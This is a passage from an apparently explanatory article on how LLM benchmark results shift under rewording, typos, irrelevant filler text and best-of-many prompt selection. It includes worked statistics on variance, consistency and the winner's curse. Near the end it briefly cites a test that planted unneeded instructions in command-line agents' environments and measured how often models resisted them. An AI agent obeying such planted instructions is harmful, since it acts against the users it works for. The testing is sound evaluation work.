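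Scores fell most on HumanEval, where word-level edits lowered Llama-3.3-70B from 47.6% to 1.8% and Qwen3-32B from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models copied the errors into their programs, writing expressions such as "i nt(numbe r)" that cannot run. The check that edits preserved meaning did not include programming problems, and splitting a variable name arguably changes the name.

On GSM8K, padding lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 65.1% to 20.5%, while added text raised Llama-3.3-70B's from 53.8% to 65.6%. Zhu and colleagues had measured 95% for the same Llama model on 100 unedited GSM8K problems. The 53.8% baseline suggests that the prompt or the answer extraction was substantially lowering the model's score before any edit.

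### Dividing the variance

A fall in accuracy can't show how many answers depend on the wording, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out. Romanou and colleagues therefore also split the variance of a model's marks into a part due to question difficulty and a part due to the prompt.

Let each mark be 1 or 0, and let pᵢ be the share of the versions of question i that the model gets right. Let m be the model's accuracy over all questions and versions. Marks of 0 and 1 with an average of m have a variance of m(1 − m). In the same way, the marks for question i have a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) around their own average. The total then divides into two parts:

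m(1 − m) = variance of the pᵢ + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

This holds because the variance of the pᵢ is the average of pᵢ² minus m², and the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is m minus the average of pᵢ². Adding them cancels the average of pᵢ² and leaves m − m², which is the total.

Suppose a model answers four versions of each of three questions.

| Question | Versions answered correctly | pᵢ | Squared distance of pᵢ from m | pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) |
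|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.083 |

The total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Differences between the questions account for 0.167 of it and differences between versions of the same question for 0.083. The brittleness score is the second part divided by the total, so here it is one third.

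The score was about a half for most of the open models and lower, but still above a quarter, for the two commercial models. It was above a half on MMLU and GPQA, while question difficulty was the main factor on the other four multiple-choice sets.

A high score doesn't necessarily mean that many answers change. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 questions right in only half of their versions. If it always gets the other 90 right, the prompt accounts for 0.025 of a total variance of 0.0475, and the score is 53%. If it always gets 45 of the others right and 45 wrong, the total variance is 0.25 and the score is only 10%, even though the same 10 questions are fragile. Romanou and colleagues similarly attribute the high scores of MMLU and GPQA to many models now doing about equally well on them. The score also depends on which edits are used, since harsher ones would raise it for every model.

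The prompt's share is an upper bound because the researchers ran each version only once. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of getting question 2 right however the question is worded. Four single runs will often give two right answers, exactly as in the table, and the calculation will attribute the whole 0.083 to the prompt. Running each version 10 times would separate the two explanations. A model that is merely unsure would get about 5 of 10 right under every version, while one that depends on the wording might get 10 of 10 under two versions and none under the others. A full division of the variance therefore has three parts:

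total = question difficulty + effect of the prompt + chance variation between runs

Romanou and colleagues assume that the last part is close to zero when the model chooses tokens almost deterministically. This assumption may not hold for models that reason at length before answering. Wang found that when two models answer the same questions, chance variation in their replies usually contributes more noise than the choice of questions.

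*Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) avoided variation between runs by using a scoring method that gives identical results every time. It varied the wording of the instructions and the order of the answer options. For every model, a single version of the prompt measured the questions' difficulty with a reliability of at most 0.65, so at least 35% of the apparent differences in difficulty came from that version and would not carry over to others. Prompt effects can therefore be large even without variation between runs, though reordering the options, which Brittlebench doesn't do, may account for part of this result.

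### Changes in ranking

Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open models on each benchmark before and after each edit. The order changed in 63% of cases, counting any change, even two models with nearly equal scores switching places. Some of these switches would probably also occur if the researchers reran the unedited questions.

In a ranking of six models, swapping two neighbours lowers Spearman's correlation from 1 to 0.94, and swapping three separate pairs of neighbours lowers it to 0.83. Without worked examples, the average correlation was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation and 0.82 for typos, but only 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for line breaks. Quotation marks lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 16.5 points and Qwen3-4B's by only 7.2, which put the smaller model ahead.

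The presentation of worked examples can have an even larger effect. On ARC-Easy, Li and Ni found that Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points without examples but trailed it by 16.6 points with two examples. Averaging the two settings would have put Qwen ahead and hidden the reversal. When they presented the examples as earlier turns in a chat, Llama's score no longer dropped.

### Step-by-step reasoning

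Written reasoning gives a model a chance to work out what a damaged question means. Romanou and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 4.5 with three harmful word-level edits (typos, deleted words and extra spaces). The edits lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 89.2% without step-by-step reasoning and from 93.0% to 90.6% with it. These figures are higher than in the main results, partly because they pool all the questions, which gives large benchmarks more weight. They also leave out questions where the program could not extract an answer.

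Reasoning reduced the accuracy lost to the edits from 2.79 points to 2.38. Even this small benefit seems to come from the model's higher overall accuracy with reasoning, since the edits raised the error rate by about a third in both cases, from 8.0% to 10.8% without reasoning and from 7.0% to 9.4% with it.

The researchers suggest that reasoning helps only if the edit leaves the reasoning intact. As evidence, they had GPT-5 rate the reasoning from 0 to 100. It gave slightly lower ratings to reasoning about edited questions and higher ratings to reasoning that led to correct answers. But GPT-5's instructions included the correct answer, so the ratings may partly reflect whether the reasoning pointed towards it.

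### Whether capability brings robustness

Romanou and colleagues conclude that commercial frontier models are about as sensitive to edits as open ones. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that this kind of result comes from testing models on difficult tasks. In their view, a model that has mastered a task will answer consistently however the question is written, so researchers can give robustness less separate attention.

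The study tested nine open models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. Each question appeared in 24 configurations, which combined two wordings, two numbers of worked examples, two temperatures and three noise conditions. The noise conditions were no noise, a different character in place of the spaces, and random text at both ends of the prompt. A model counted as consistent on a question only if it gave the same answer in all 24 configurations.

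The easiest task was IMDB, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative. The models scored 95% to 97% and were consistent on 81% to 94% of the reviews. Across all model-dataset combinations, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency. Xie and colleagues found a similar but weaker relationship, in which average performance explained 70% of the variation in spread between rewordings.

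Some of this relationship is unavoidable, since high scores leave little room for variation. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare the models with a random baseline to show that this isn't the full explanation. A model that is right 97% of the time, independently in each configuration, would be right in all 24 on 0.97²⁴ = 48% of the questions. The tested models did much better, but the baseline assumes that all questions are equally hard. A model that always misjudges the same three ambiguous reviews out of 100 and always gets the others right would also score 97%, with perfect consistency. Beating the baseline therefore shows that errors are concentrated on certain questions, as one would expect on almost any test.

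Models with similar accuracy can also differ in consistency. The two models in OpenAI's open gpt-oss family scored within a point of each other on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts, but the larger one was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller one on 56%.

A model can be consistent without being competent. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also analysed ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables, which measures robustness by how little a model's score on each question varies. On its FinQA dataset, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest robustness score of 14 models, at 0.63, mainly because it nearly always failed, with an accuracy of only 4%.

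The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions. The relationship Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found is mainly between tasks, with models answering easy ones more consistently than hard ones. It doesn't show that a stronger model will be more consistent on a task that is still hard for it. Their noise was also milder than putting typos in half the words, and they tested no commercial models. Even on IMDB, between 6% and 19% of the reviews got at least one different answer, though some of those differences may be due to chance, since the models ran at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.6.

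Larger models aren't always more consistent across prompts. Sadrieh describes a 2024 study by Cao and colleagues in which the standard deviation of performance across prompts rose slightly, from 0.133 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to 0.156 for the 70-billion-parameter version, even as average performance improved.

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 models of different sizes, from 270 million to 235 billion parameters. One set of edits replaced words with synonyms, and another changed the sentence structure, for example from active to passive. On MMLU, accuracy fell by an average of 7.7 points with synonyms and 1.6 points with structural changes.

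Replacing words with synonyms lowered larger models' scores more than smaller models' on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss. Larger models lost less than smaller ones on SQuAD, where the model finds answers in Wikipedia passages (−0.47), and on AMEGA, a set of open medical questions (−0.67). Kostić and colleagues conclude that larger models are not reliably more robust.

The MMLU correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the smallest models had almost no accuracy above chance to lose. Before the edits, Gemma 3 270M scored 13.3% and Llama 3.2 1B scored 25.7%, about the level of guessing. As a share of the points each model had above 25%, the largest model, Qwen3-235B, lost less than Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen3-235B lost 9.4 of its 60.5 points, or 16%, while Llama 3.1 8B lost 8.1 of 37.8, or 21%.

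Some of the synonyms probably also changed the meaning. In one question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct answer changed from "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory, to "Ladder of necessities". A wrong option, "Expectancy-value", became "Anticipation-benefit". Someone who knows the theories could fail to recognise them under these names. The researchers told the language model that made the substitutions to keep specialist terms, but they don't describe any human check of the results. Llama-3.3-70B lost 9.3 points on MMLU with these synonyms. With GPT-4o's rewordings in Brittlebench, the same model lost an average of only 0.8 points across six benchmarks. The way researchers produce a paraphrase may therefore matter more than the size of the model being tested.

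On MMLU, the order of the 23 models hardly changed, although Kostić and colleagues also describe leaderboards as unstable. Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in reverse order, was 0.98 after the synonym substitutions, or about 3 reversed pairs out of 253. On AMEGA, tau was 0.89, or about 14 reversed pairs. Brittlebench's six open models are closer in ability, so small losses can more easily change their order.

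Evidence from agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps, also suggests that more capable models aren't automatically more reliable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models and found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose much more. Besides sensitivity to prompts, its measure of reliability includes how much results vary between identical runs and how well a model's stated confidence matches its success. For prompts, the paper divides accuracy on paraphrased instructions by accuracy on the originals. This ratio reflects only the net change, so it can miss flips that cancel out.

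### Consistency in the newest models

The strongest models of late 2026 are much more capable than the ones in Brittlebench. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 recent models on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families of four, each with an original prompt and three variants that change details such as names, clause order or image layout. The variants keep the task's logic and difficulty but sometimes change its answer, so not all of them preserve meaning.

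Each model answered every prompt six times. The consistency score is the chance that a model gets all four prompts in a family right four times each, or 16 right answers in a row. If a model got c of the six runs of a prompt right, the chance that four runs drawn from the six are all right is

(number of ways to choose 4 from c) ÷ (number of ways to choose 4 from 6)

This is 1 if all six runs are right, 5/15 = 1/3 if five are, 1/15 if four are, and 0 if fewer are. The family's score is the product of these values for its four prompts, so one wrong answer in 24 runs lowers the score from 1 to 1/3, although single-try accuracy is still 96%.

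The five best models got 96% to 98% of single tries right, but their average consistency score was 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% for consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind on single tries and 29.4 points behind on consistency. A small part of that gap came from refusals, which counted as failures. If failures were spread randomly across prompts, a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy would get 16 in a row right about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). Its actual consistency score is much higher because its failures were concentrated on a few prompts.

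Kelly and colleagues ran each prompt six times, so they could separate steady failures from chance. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from prompts that a model got wrong every time. The rest came from prompts that it got right in some runs and wrong in others. A researcher who ran each prompt only once could mistake that variation for an effect of wording.

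The steady failures mostly depended on the particular variant. For the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had only one troublesome prompt. The model answered the other three correctly in all six runs, so it had the skill the task required. But different models often failed on the same variant. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same prompt, with 78 wrong answers in 108 runs, compared with 11 wrong answers on the other three prompts combined. Such a prompt is probably harder for current models in general, so failures on it probably aren't arbitrary reactions to wording.

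The results probably overstate how often these models fail on everyday requests, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. Individual human testers working without tools answered 90.8% of the original prompts correctly, and the researchers did not test whether the testers were consistent across variants.

Errors in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers. The nine best models had consistency scores of 83% to 97% on text-only families and 64% to 89% on families with images.

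Extra reasoning helped several of these models far more than step-by-step reasoning had helped Claude Opus 4.5 with typos. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its consistency score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra's overall score rose from 74.3% to 92.4%, but extra effort made almost no difference for Gemini 4 Neon.

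## Meaningless text placed before the question

Brittlebench's padding edits put a few quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around a prompt. In *The Illusion of Robustness* (July 2026), Zhang, Koyejo and Yang put about 10,000 tokens of gibberish before the prompt. The average accuracy of strong models often hardly changed, but their accuracy on individual questions rose or fell, sometimes by a lot. The researchers call this context-induced instability. They asked every question many times so they could separate this instability from the variation that occurs without any edit.

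### Pseudo-words and repeated trials

The researchers built a vocabulary of 10,000 pseudo-words, such as "grfogdm" and "wzkco", by combining letters at random and filtering out English words. They placed strings of these pseudo-words before the question as context. Models are more likely to output tokens that have already appeared in a prompt, relevant or not. The pseudo-words share very little with the questions and answers, so such copying is unlikely to explain the results.

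The eight models were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, along with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Grok 4.20, Mistral Large 3 and a version of Gemini 3.1. The four benchmarks were MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam (very difficult expert questions) and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions). The researchers used 190 questions from GPQA Diamond and 500 from each of the others.

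Each model answered each question 20 times without a context and 20 times with one. The prompt asked for an answer and a brief explanation, and an AI judge marked the final answer in each reply. The first-token problem in older studies therefore can't explain the results.

### Two measures of change

If a model gets a question right in 16 of 20 trials without the context and in 8 of 20 with it, its accuracy on that question falls from 80% to 40%, a change of −40 points. Zhang and colleagues summarise these changes in two ways. Instability is the average size of the change per question, ignoring its direction. Worst-tail degradation is the average loss among the 10% of questions that lose the most. With Δᵢ as the change on question i,

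instability = average of |Δᵢ| over all questions

worst-tail degradation = −(average of Δᵢ over the worst 10% of questions)

The table gives an example with ten questions.

| Question | Accuracy without context | Accuracy with context | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 (each) | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 6 | 95% | 100% | +5 |
| 7 | 80% | 40% | −40 |
| 8 | 60% | 85% | +25 |
| 9 | 45% | 60% | +15 |
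| 10 | 10% | 5% | −5 |
| Average | 69% | 69% | 0 |

The average doesn't change. Instability is (5 + 40 + 25 + 15 + 5) ÷ 10 = 9 points. The worst 10% of the ten questions is question 7 alone, so worst-tail degradation is 40 points.

### Subtracting the noise

Both measures would be above zero even if the context did nothing. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting a question right on each trial. Its accuracy on two sets of 20 trials will differ by about 13 percentage points on average, and this counts towards instability because positive and negative differences don't cancel.

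With ten such questions and no real effect, the largest apparent loss would average about 24 points. Selecting the questions with the largest measured losses makes the problem worse because it favors those the model happened to answer well without the context or badly with it, and the same trials then determine the size of the reported loss.

Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise floor with a bootstrap, resampling the real data to create 1,000 artificial experiments in which the context had no effect. They calculated both measures for each experiment and subtracted the resulting noise floor from the observed values. On GPQA Diamond, noise accounted for 16.8 of the 28.9 points of worst-tail degradation observed for GPT-5.5.

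The researchers also checked the tail with a split-sample method, dividing the trials into two halves. They used the first half to identify the worst 10% of questions and the second half to measure how much accuracy those questions lost. A question that ranked among the worst 10% only by chance will, on average, show no loss in the second half. They repeated this over 200 random splits because a single split gives an imprecise estimate.

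On MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, the split-sample estimates were higher than the bootstrap-corrected ones for all eight models, by 1.6 to 8.5 points. Subtracting the full noise floor probably removes too much when some losses are real and large, because chance then has less effect on which questions rank last. The bootstrap-corrected figures are therefore more likely to understate the tail than to overstate it.

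### Steady averages and large losses

GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on each of the four benchmarks, but its worst tail lost up to 12.2 points after the noise correction. Mistral Large 3's worst tail lost up to 53.2 points. The table gives the corrected results on two benchmarks, accurate to within 0.1 points.

| Model | MMLU-Pro, instability | MMLU-Pro, worst tail | GPQA Diamond, instability | GPQA Diamond, worst tail |
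|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.4 | 10.0 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 26.2 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.3 | 19.7 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.8 | 15.9 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 5.4 | 21.4 | 6.6 | 22.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8.4 | 47.3 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3.7 | 15.3 | 1.3 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 5.9 | 17.6 | 13.6 | 21.6 |

The tail on GPQA Diamond contains only 19 questions, so these figures are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.5's split-sample estimate runs from 6.9 to 24.4 points, which excludes zero, but the order of models with similar results means little.

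If the worst-affected ten questions in every hundred each lose 12 percentage points of accuracy, someone who asks all hundred once can expect about 1.2 extra wrong answers from those ten. If each loses 53 points, the figure is about 5.3. Gains on other questions offset these losses in the average, but they don't help a user who asked one of the ten.

In one example, GPT-5.4 without reasoning had to compute 22 ÷ 2 + 9. Without the context, it began its reply with the wrong option, 19, then corrected itself to 20 after working out the sum. With the context, it began with the same option and incorrectly wrote that 11 + 9 = 19. In another example, the context helped. The question asked for the lowest price at which a manufacturer could sell a saw without a short-term loss. GPT-5.4 wrongly included overheads without the context but left them out with it.

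### Which questions change

Meaningless text placed before the question mostly affects different questions in different models. The correlation between two models' changes across questions was close to zero.

Noise could hide a real correlation between models, so Zhang and colleagues checked how consistent each model's changes were. They split each model's trials in half, calculated the change on every question in each half, and correlated the two sets of results. The average correlation was 0.73 on MMLU-Pro and between 0.50 and 0.62 on the other benchmarks. From this they calculated that, on MMLU-Pro, a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would still have appeared as at least 0.22, so noise alone does not explain the lack of agreement between models.

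Meaningless text can affect even the same model differently before and after its final training. For Gemma 4 12B, the correlation between the two versions was 0.01.

Uncertainty predicts how much accuracy changes when the text is added, but not whether it rises or falls. For GPT-5.4, the researchers measured uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy on a question without the added text. This measure is highest when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%. Its correlation with the squared change in accuracy was 0.21, about half the maximum observable given the noise, while its correlation with the change itself was near zero.

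Part of this link could be an artefact of using percentages. If the context adds 0.5 to the log-odds, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), a probability of 50% rises to 62% but one of 95% rises only to 97%. The correlation was also 0.21 when the researchers measured changes in log-odds, so the use of percentages doesn't fully explain the link. When they simulated the same log-odds shift on every question, the correlations were between −0.02 and 0.04. The result fits the margin account, in which a disturbance more easily changes answers that are close to a tie.

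The researchers also tried random real tokens, web pages, and earlier questions from the same benchmark with their answers. The earlier questions caused the most instability on both benchmarks, perhaps because they resemble the task. The type of context also partly determined which questions were affected. The changes from different types of context had an average correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA, so there was some overlap.

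### Length, reasoning and training

Ten pseudo-word tokens were enough to cause measurable instability. The effect on GPT-5.4's worst tail kept growing up to 10,000 tokens, while the effect on GPT-5.5's levelled off after 100.

Longer contexts also affected different questions. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens correlated at 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but at only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000. Testing with a short context therefore can't identify the questions that a long one will affect.

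Reasoning reduces the instability but doesn't eliminate it. Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from none to low sharply reduced both measures and largely closed the gap with GPT-5.5. Raising the effort from medium to high did not further reduce the worst tail of either model.

GPT-4.1 has no separate reasoning mode, so the researchers asked it to think step by step. Its worst-tail degradation fell from 19.7 points to 6.4 on MMLU-Pro and from 22.7 to 3.7 on GPQA Diamond, but only from 11.8 to 7.6 on SimpleQA. Reasoning gives a model a chance to catch a calculation error, but it is less useful when the model has recalled the wrong fact.

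Zhang and colleagues tested published copies of the open model OLMo-3 7B from different points in its training to see when the instability arises. They used 500 MMLU questions and recorded the probability of the correct option, which avoids the noise from repeated trials. Instability emerged gradually in early training as performance improved. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example replies, then raised instability substantially but changed accuracy only modestly. The next stage, which trains the model to prefer better replies over worse ones, increased both instability and accuracy.

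Final training also raised worst-tail degradation in two other models, from 13.7 to 21.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and from 24.5 to 40.7 for Gemma 4 12B. One possible reason is that final training makes a model's probabilities more extreme. On a question where two answers were nearly tied, the probability of one might then fall from 90% to 10% instead of from 60% to 40%, even though the model switches between the same answers in both cases. The study doesn't separate this explanation from a greater tendency to change answers.

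### Contexts that lower the average

Irrelevant text sometimes lowers average accuracy. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put a long passage of Shakespeare before difficult questions. On GPQA Diamond, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%, while Gemini 3 Flash Preview's stayed at 89.6%. In Zhang and colleagues' study, gpt-oss-120b's average accuracy on the same benchmark can't have changed by more than 6.6 points, because that was the average size of its changes before the noise correction.

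The amount of reasoning may explain much of this difference, because models that reason at length can lose more accuracy if a context makes them stop early. In Rodionov and colleagues' test, gpt-oss-120b wrote an average of 10,762 reasoning tokens per question without the extra text and 3,711 with it. In Zhang and colleagues' test of reasoning effort, the same model wrote 2,041 tokens at the highest setting and 1,631 with the pseudo-words, and its accuracy barely changed.

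To test whether the context itself causes early stopping, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning by Qwen3-32B, removed the last 64 tokens and let the model continue. It ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases when the prompt had no extra text and in 46% when it had 16,000 tokens of extra text. Words that often introduce a second check, such as "wait" and "but", became less common. But shorter reasoning doesn't always reduce accuracy much. Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote 74% fewer reasoning tokens on GPQA Diamond when an unrelated problem came earlier in the conversation, and its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points.

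Some kinds of filler lower scores more than others, at least for small models. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% on MMLU without filler, 57.5% with neutral text that brought the prompt to 4,096 tokens, and 36.0% with blank space of the same length. The blank space had no such effect at 2,048 tokens. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that 30,000 tokens of blank space lowered Llama-3-8B's scores by up to 20 points, but Gemini 2.0's score on school mathematics improved at that length.

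Meaningless text can also raise the average score. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) found that it did so when placed between the system prompt and the question, but not in the other positions tested. Placing it at the end of the prompt made the model repeat the tokens and score zero. In *Spurious Prompts* (2026), Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues searched for irrelevant prompts that raise accuracy.

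### Small mistakes and rewordings

Much smaller and more natural edits can also change many answers while leaving average accuracy nearly the same. In *perturber*, replacing a word with one that people often confuse with it, such as "of" with "off", changed about fifty ARC-Challenge answers per model. It lowered accuracy by an average of 0.85 points, or about 10 of the benchmark's 1,172 questions. If none of the fifty changes was from one wrong answer to another, about 30 went from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right.

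In one case, the question became "Which off the following is NOT a form of precipitation?" and the model's answer changed from wind to snow, although the answer options stayed the same.

The study scored answers by log-likelihood, which involves no random sampling. At the rate Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured, rounding differences would change only about two of the 1,172 answers, so run-to-run variation probably accounts for few of the fifty changes. But log-likelihood scoring can exaggerate sensitivity, and the paper doesn't name the models. The results are better evidence that offsetting flips exist than of how common they are in the replies users see.

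Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, gave four models questions from three benchmarks, putting each question in seven equivalent wordings and asking each wording five times. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers to different wordings of a question differed in correctness more often than two answers to the same wording. For Qwen3 8B on TruthfulQA, they differed 17.2% of the time across wordings and 6.6% of the time within the same wording. In the exception, the model got only about 1% of the questions right, so its answers could rarely differ in correctness.

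They also show why two models with equal averages can suit different uses. Let A be the share of a question's wordings that a model answers correctly. For k independently chosen wordings,

chance that all k succeed = Aᵏ

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − A)ᵏ

Suppose one model gets the same 60% of questions right in every wording and the rest wrong, while another has an independent 60% chance of getting each wording of each question right. Both average 60%. With five wordings, the first model gets all five right on 60% of the questions, and the second on only 0.6⁵ = 8%. But the second gets at least one right on 1 − 0.4⁵ = 99% of the questions, while the first stays at 60%. The second model would be better for a user who can check answers and try again, and the first for a user who needs the first answer to be right every time.

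Real models are much less extreme, but the choice of measure still matters. Among 118 pairs of models with nearly equal averages, these two measures ranked the two models in opposite orders for about half of the pairs.

### Relying on a single answer

Even when average accuracy stays steady, irrelevant text may change the answer to a particular question, and the user can't tell from the question alone whether the text will help or hurt. The remedies are to remove text that the question doesn't need and to let the model reason.

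Old conversation is a common source of unneeded text. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), three models attempted 48 tasks each, once after a conversation that included their earlier replies and once with a fresh prompt. In 34 cases the model succeeded only with the fresh prompt, and in 5 it succeeded only after the conversation. The earlier replies weren't gibberish, and some may have contained mistakes, so the result shows that keeping them hurt performance but doesn't isolate the effect of length.

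Pseudo-words mostly affect different questions in each model, so a second model can help as a check. If two models agree, it's less likely that the pseudo-words changed the answer. But models also share mistakes. Kelly and colleagues found variants that many models failed, so agreement doesn't prove that an answer is right.

Another check is to ask the question again with a neutral sentence in front of it. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, used sentences on the same topic that don't affect the answer. Before a problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace, for example, they added that many tourists had visited an ancient castle at the weekend. They collected 30 replies with these sentences and 30 without, then measured how far the answers shifted.

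Smaller shifts were associated with correct answers. On a set of arithmetic problems, the measure rated a random correct answer above a random wrong one 91.7% of the time, compared with 86.1% for repeating the question and 50% for guessing. On MMLU's high-school statistics questions, the figure was only 59.7%, against 57.7% for repetition. The check is much more useful on some tasks than on others, and it requires 60 replies, which is too many for most everyday questions.

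### What pseudo-words can't show about agents

Agents accumulate long contexts that include tool outputs, files and their own earlier steps. Zhang and colleagues' experiment models these contexts poorly because pseudo-words are obviously irrelevant. *StabilityBench* (2026) avoids random text as unrealistic and instead adds text partly related to the question, such as remnants of an earlier conversation.

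Distractions that resemble the task can be much harder to ignore. *No More, No Less* (2026) placed unneeded instructions where command-line agents would come across them. One model, MiniMax-M2.7, resisted 88% of the instructions unrelated to its task but only 50% of those written to fit it. Pseudo-words may therefore have less effect than the text in an agent's real context.

The experiment also measures one answer at a time, whereas an agent's mistakes can build on each other or be corrected later. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Benchmarking the Residual* why a low success rate on a long task doesn't by itself show that the accumulated context lowered performance. An agent that completes each of four independent repairs 80% of the time will complete all four only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If it succeeds 10% of the time, something else is lowering its performance, which could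 be the longer text, earlier changes to the code or a failure to check its work.

Peng and colleagues cite ChainSWE, a set of 304 linked software problems, as a closer comparison. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started from correct code each time, but 36.5% when they had to continue from their own earlier changes. An agent's history can therefore lower its success on later steps, but this result doesn't establish that irrelevant text was responsible, because the code was also different.

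Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone.

Testing for such failures may also require different tasks for different agents. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) gave Claude and Codex the same 15 programming tasks, with and without files of background information. On six of the tasks, one agent sometimes passed and sometimes failed, while the other always passed or always failed. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since there were only three runs per setting, but tests using tasks chosen because one agent passes them only sometimes could miss the effect of context on another agent.

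## Reporting the best of many prompts

A developer who tries several prompts on a benchmark and reports the highest score will usually report a score that is too high. Suppose 36 prompts all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the developer tests each one on 500 questions. The standard error of each score is 1.8 points, so most of the scores will fall between 76% and 84%. The developer picks a prompt that scored 84% and publishes that figure, but on new questions the prompt would average 80%.

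This is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes it from ordinary overfitting, in which a model learns its training data too closely. Here only the model's instructions change, so the model doesn't learn anything. The bias arises because the developer uses the same questions to choose the prompt and to report its score.

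This kind of search selects one prompt for the whole benchmark. Searching for a separate edit for each question is a different technique and has much larger effects.

### How much luck adds

If N prompts are equally good and their errors are independent and roughly normal, the best score is expected to exceed the true accuracy by a number of standard errors that depends only on N. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give this number as 1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16. For the 36 prompts in the example it is about 2.1, and the standard error is 1.8 points, so the expected inflation is 2.1 × 1.8 = 3.8 points. For 100 prompts the number is still only about 2.5.

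In practice the errors aren't independent, because all the prompts face the same questions, and only the part of the error that differs between prompts can help one of them win. If the errors of any two prompts have a correlation of ρ, the expected lead of the best prompt over the average is

number of standard errors × standard error × √(1 − ρ)

With a correlation of 0.75, the square root is 0.5 and the lead is 1.9 points instead of 3.8. Real correlations vary between pairs of prompts, since a model will make almost the same mistakes on two near-identical prompts. A tester therefore has to estimate the effect of luck from the models' actual answers.

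Some prompts really are better than others, and choosing the highest score favours those too. Let s be the standard deviation of the prompts' true accuracies and e the standard deviation of the errors that differ between them. In Hu and Tang's model, the share of the winner's measured lead over the average that is real is

s² ÷ (s² + e²)

Suppose the best of 36 prompts leads the average by 4.7 points. If s is 1 point and e is 2, a fifth of the lead, about 0.9 points, is real. If s is 2 and e is 1, four fifths of it, about 3.8 points, is real. The measured scores have the same overall scatter in both cases, so telling them apart requires an estimate of e. Testing on more questions reduces e but leaves s unchanged, so a larger share of the lead will be real.

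### Estimating the chance baseline

Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, compared the gains from optimized prompts with those expected from luck alone. For each of three benchmarks, they started with an ordinary instruction, the seed prompt, and collected a pool of alternatives. Many came from prompt optimizers, programs in which a language model writes candidate prompts and the search continues from those that score best on labelled examples. The other 11 in each pool were one-line edits of the seed that changed only how strict it was, for example telling the model to call a comment toxic only if the probability was at least 70%. They ran every prompt on Gemma 3 12B at temperature zero.

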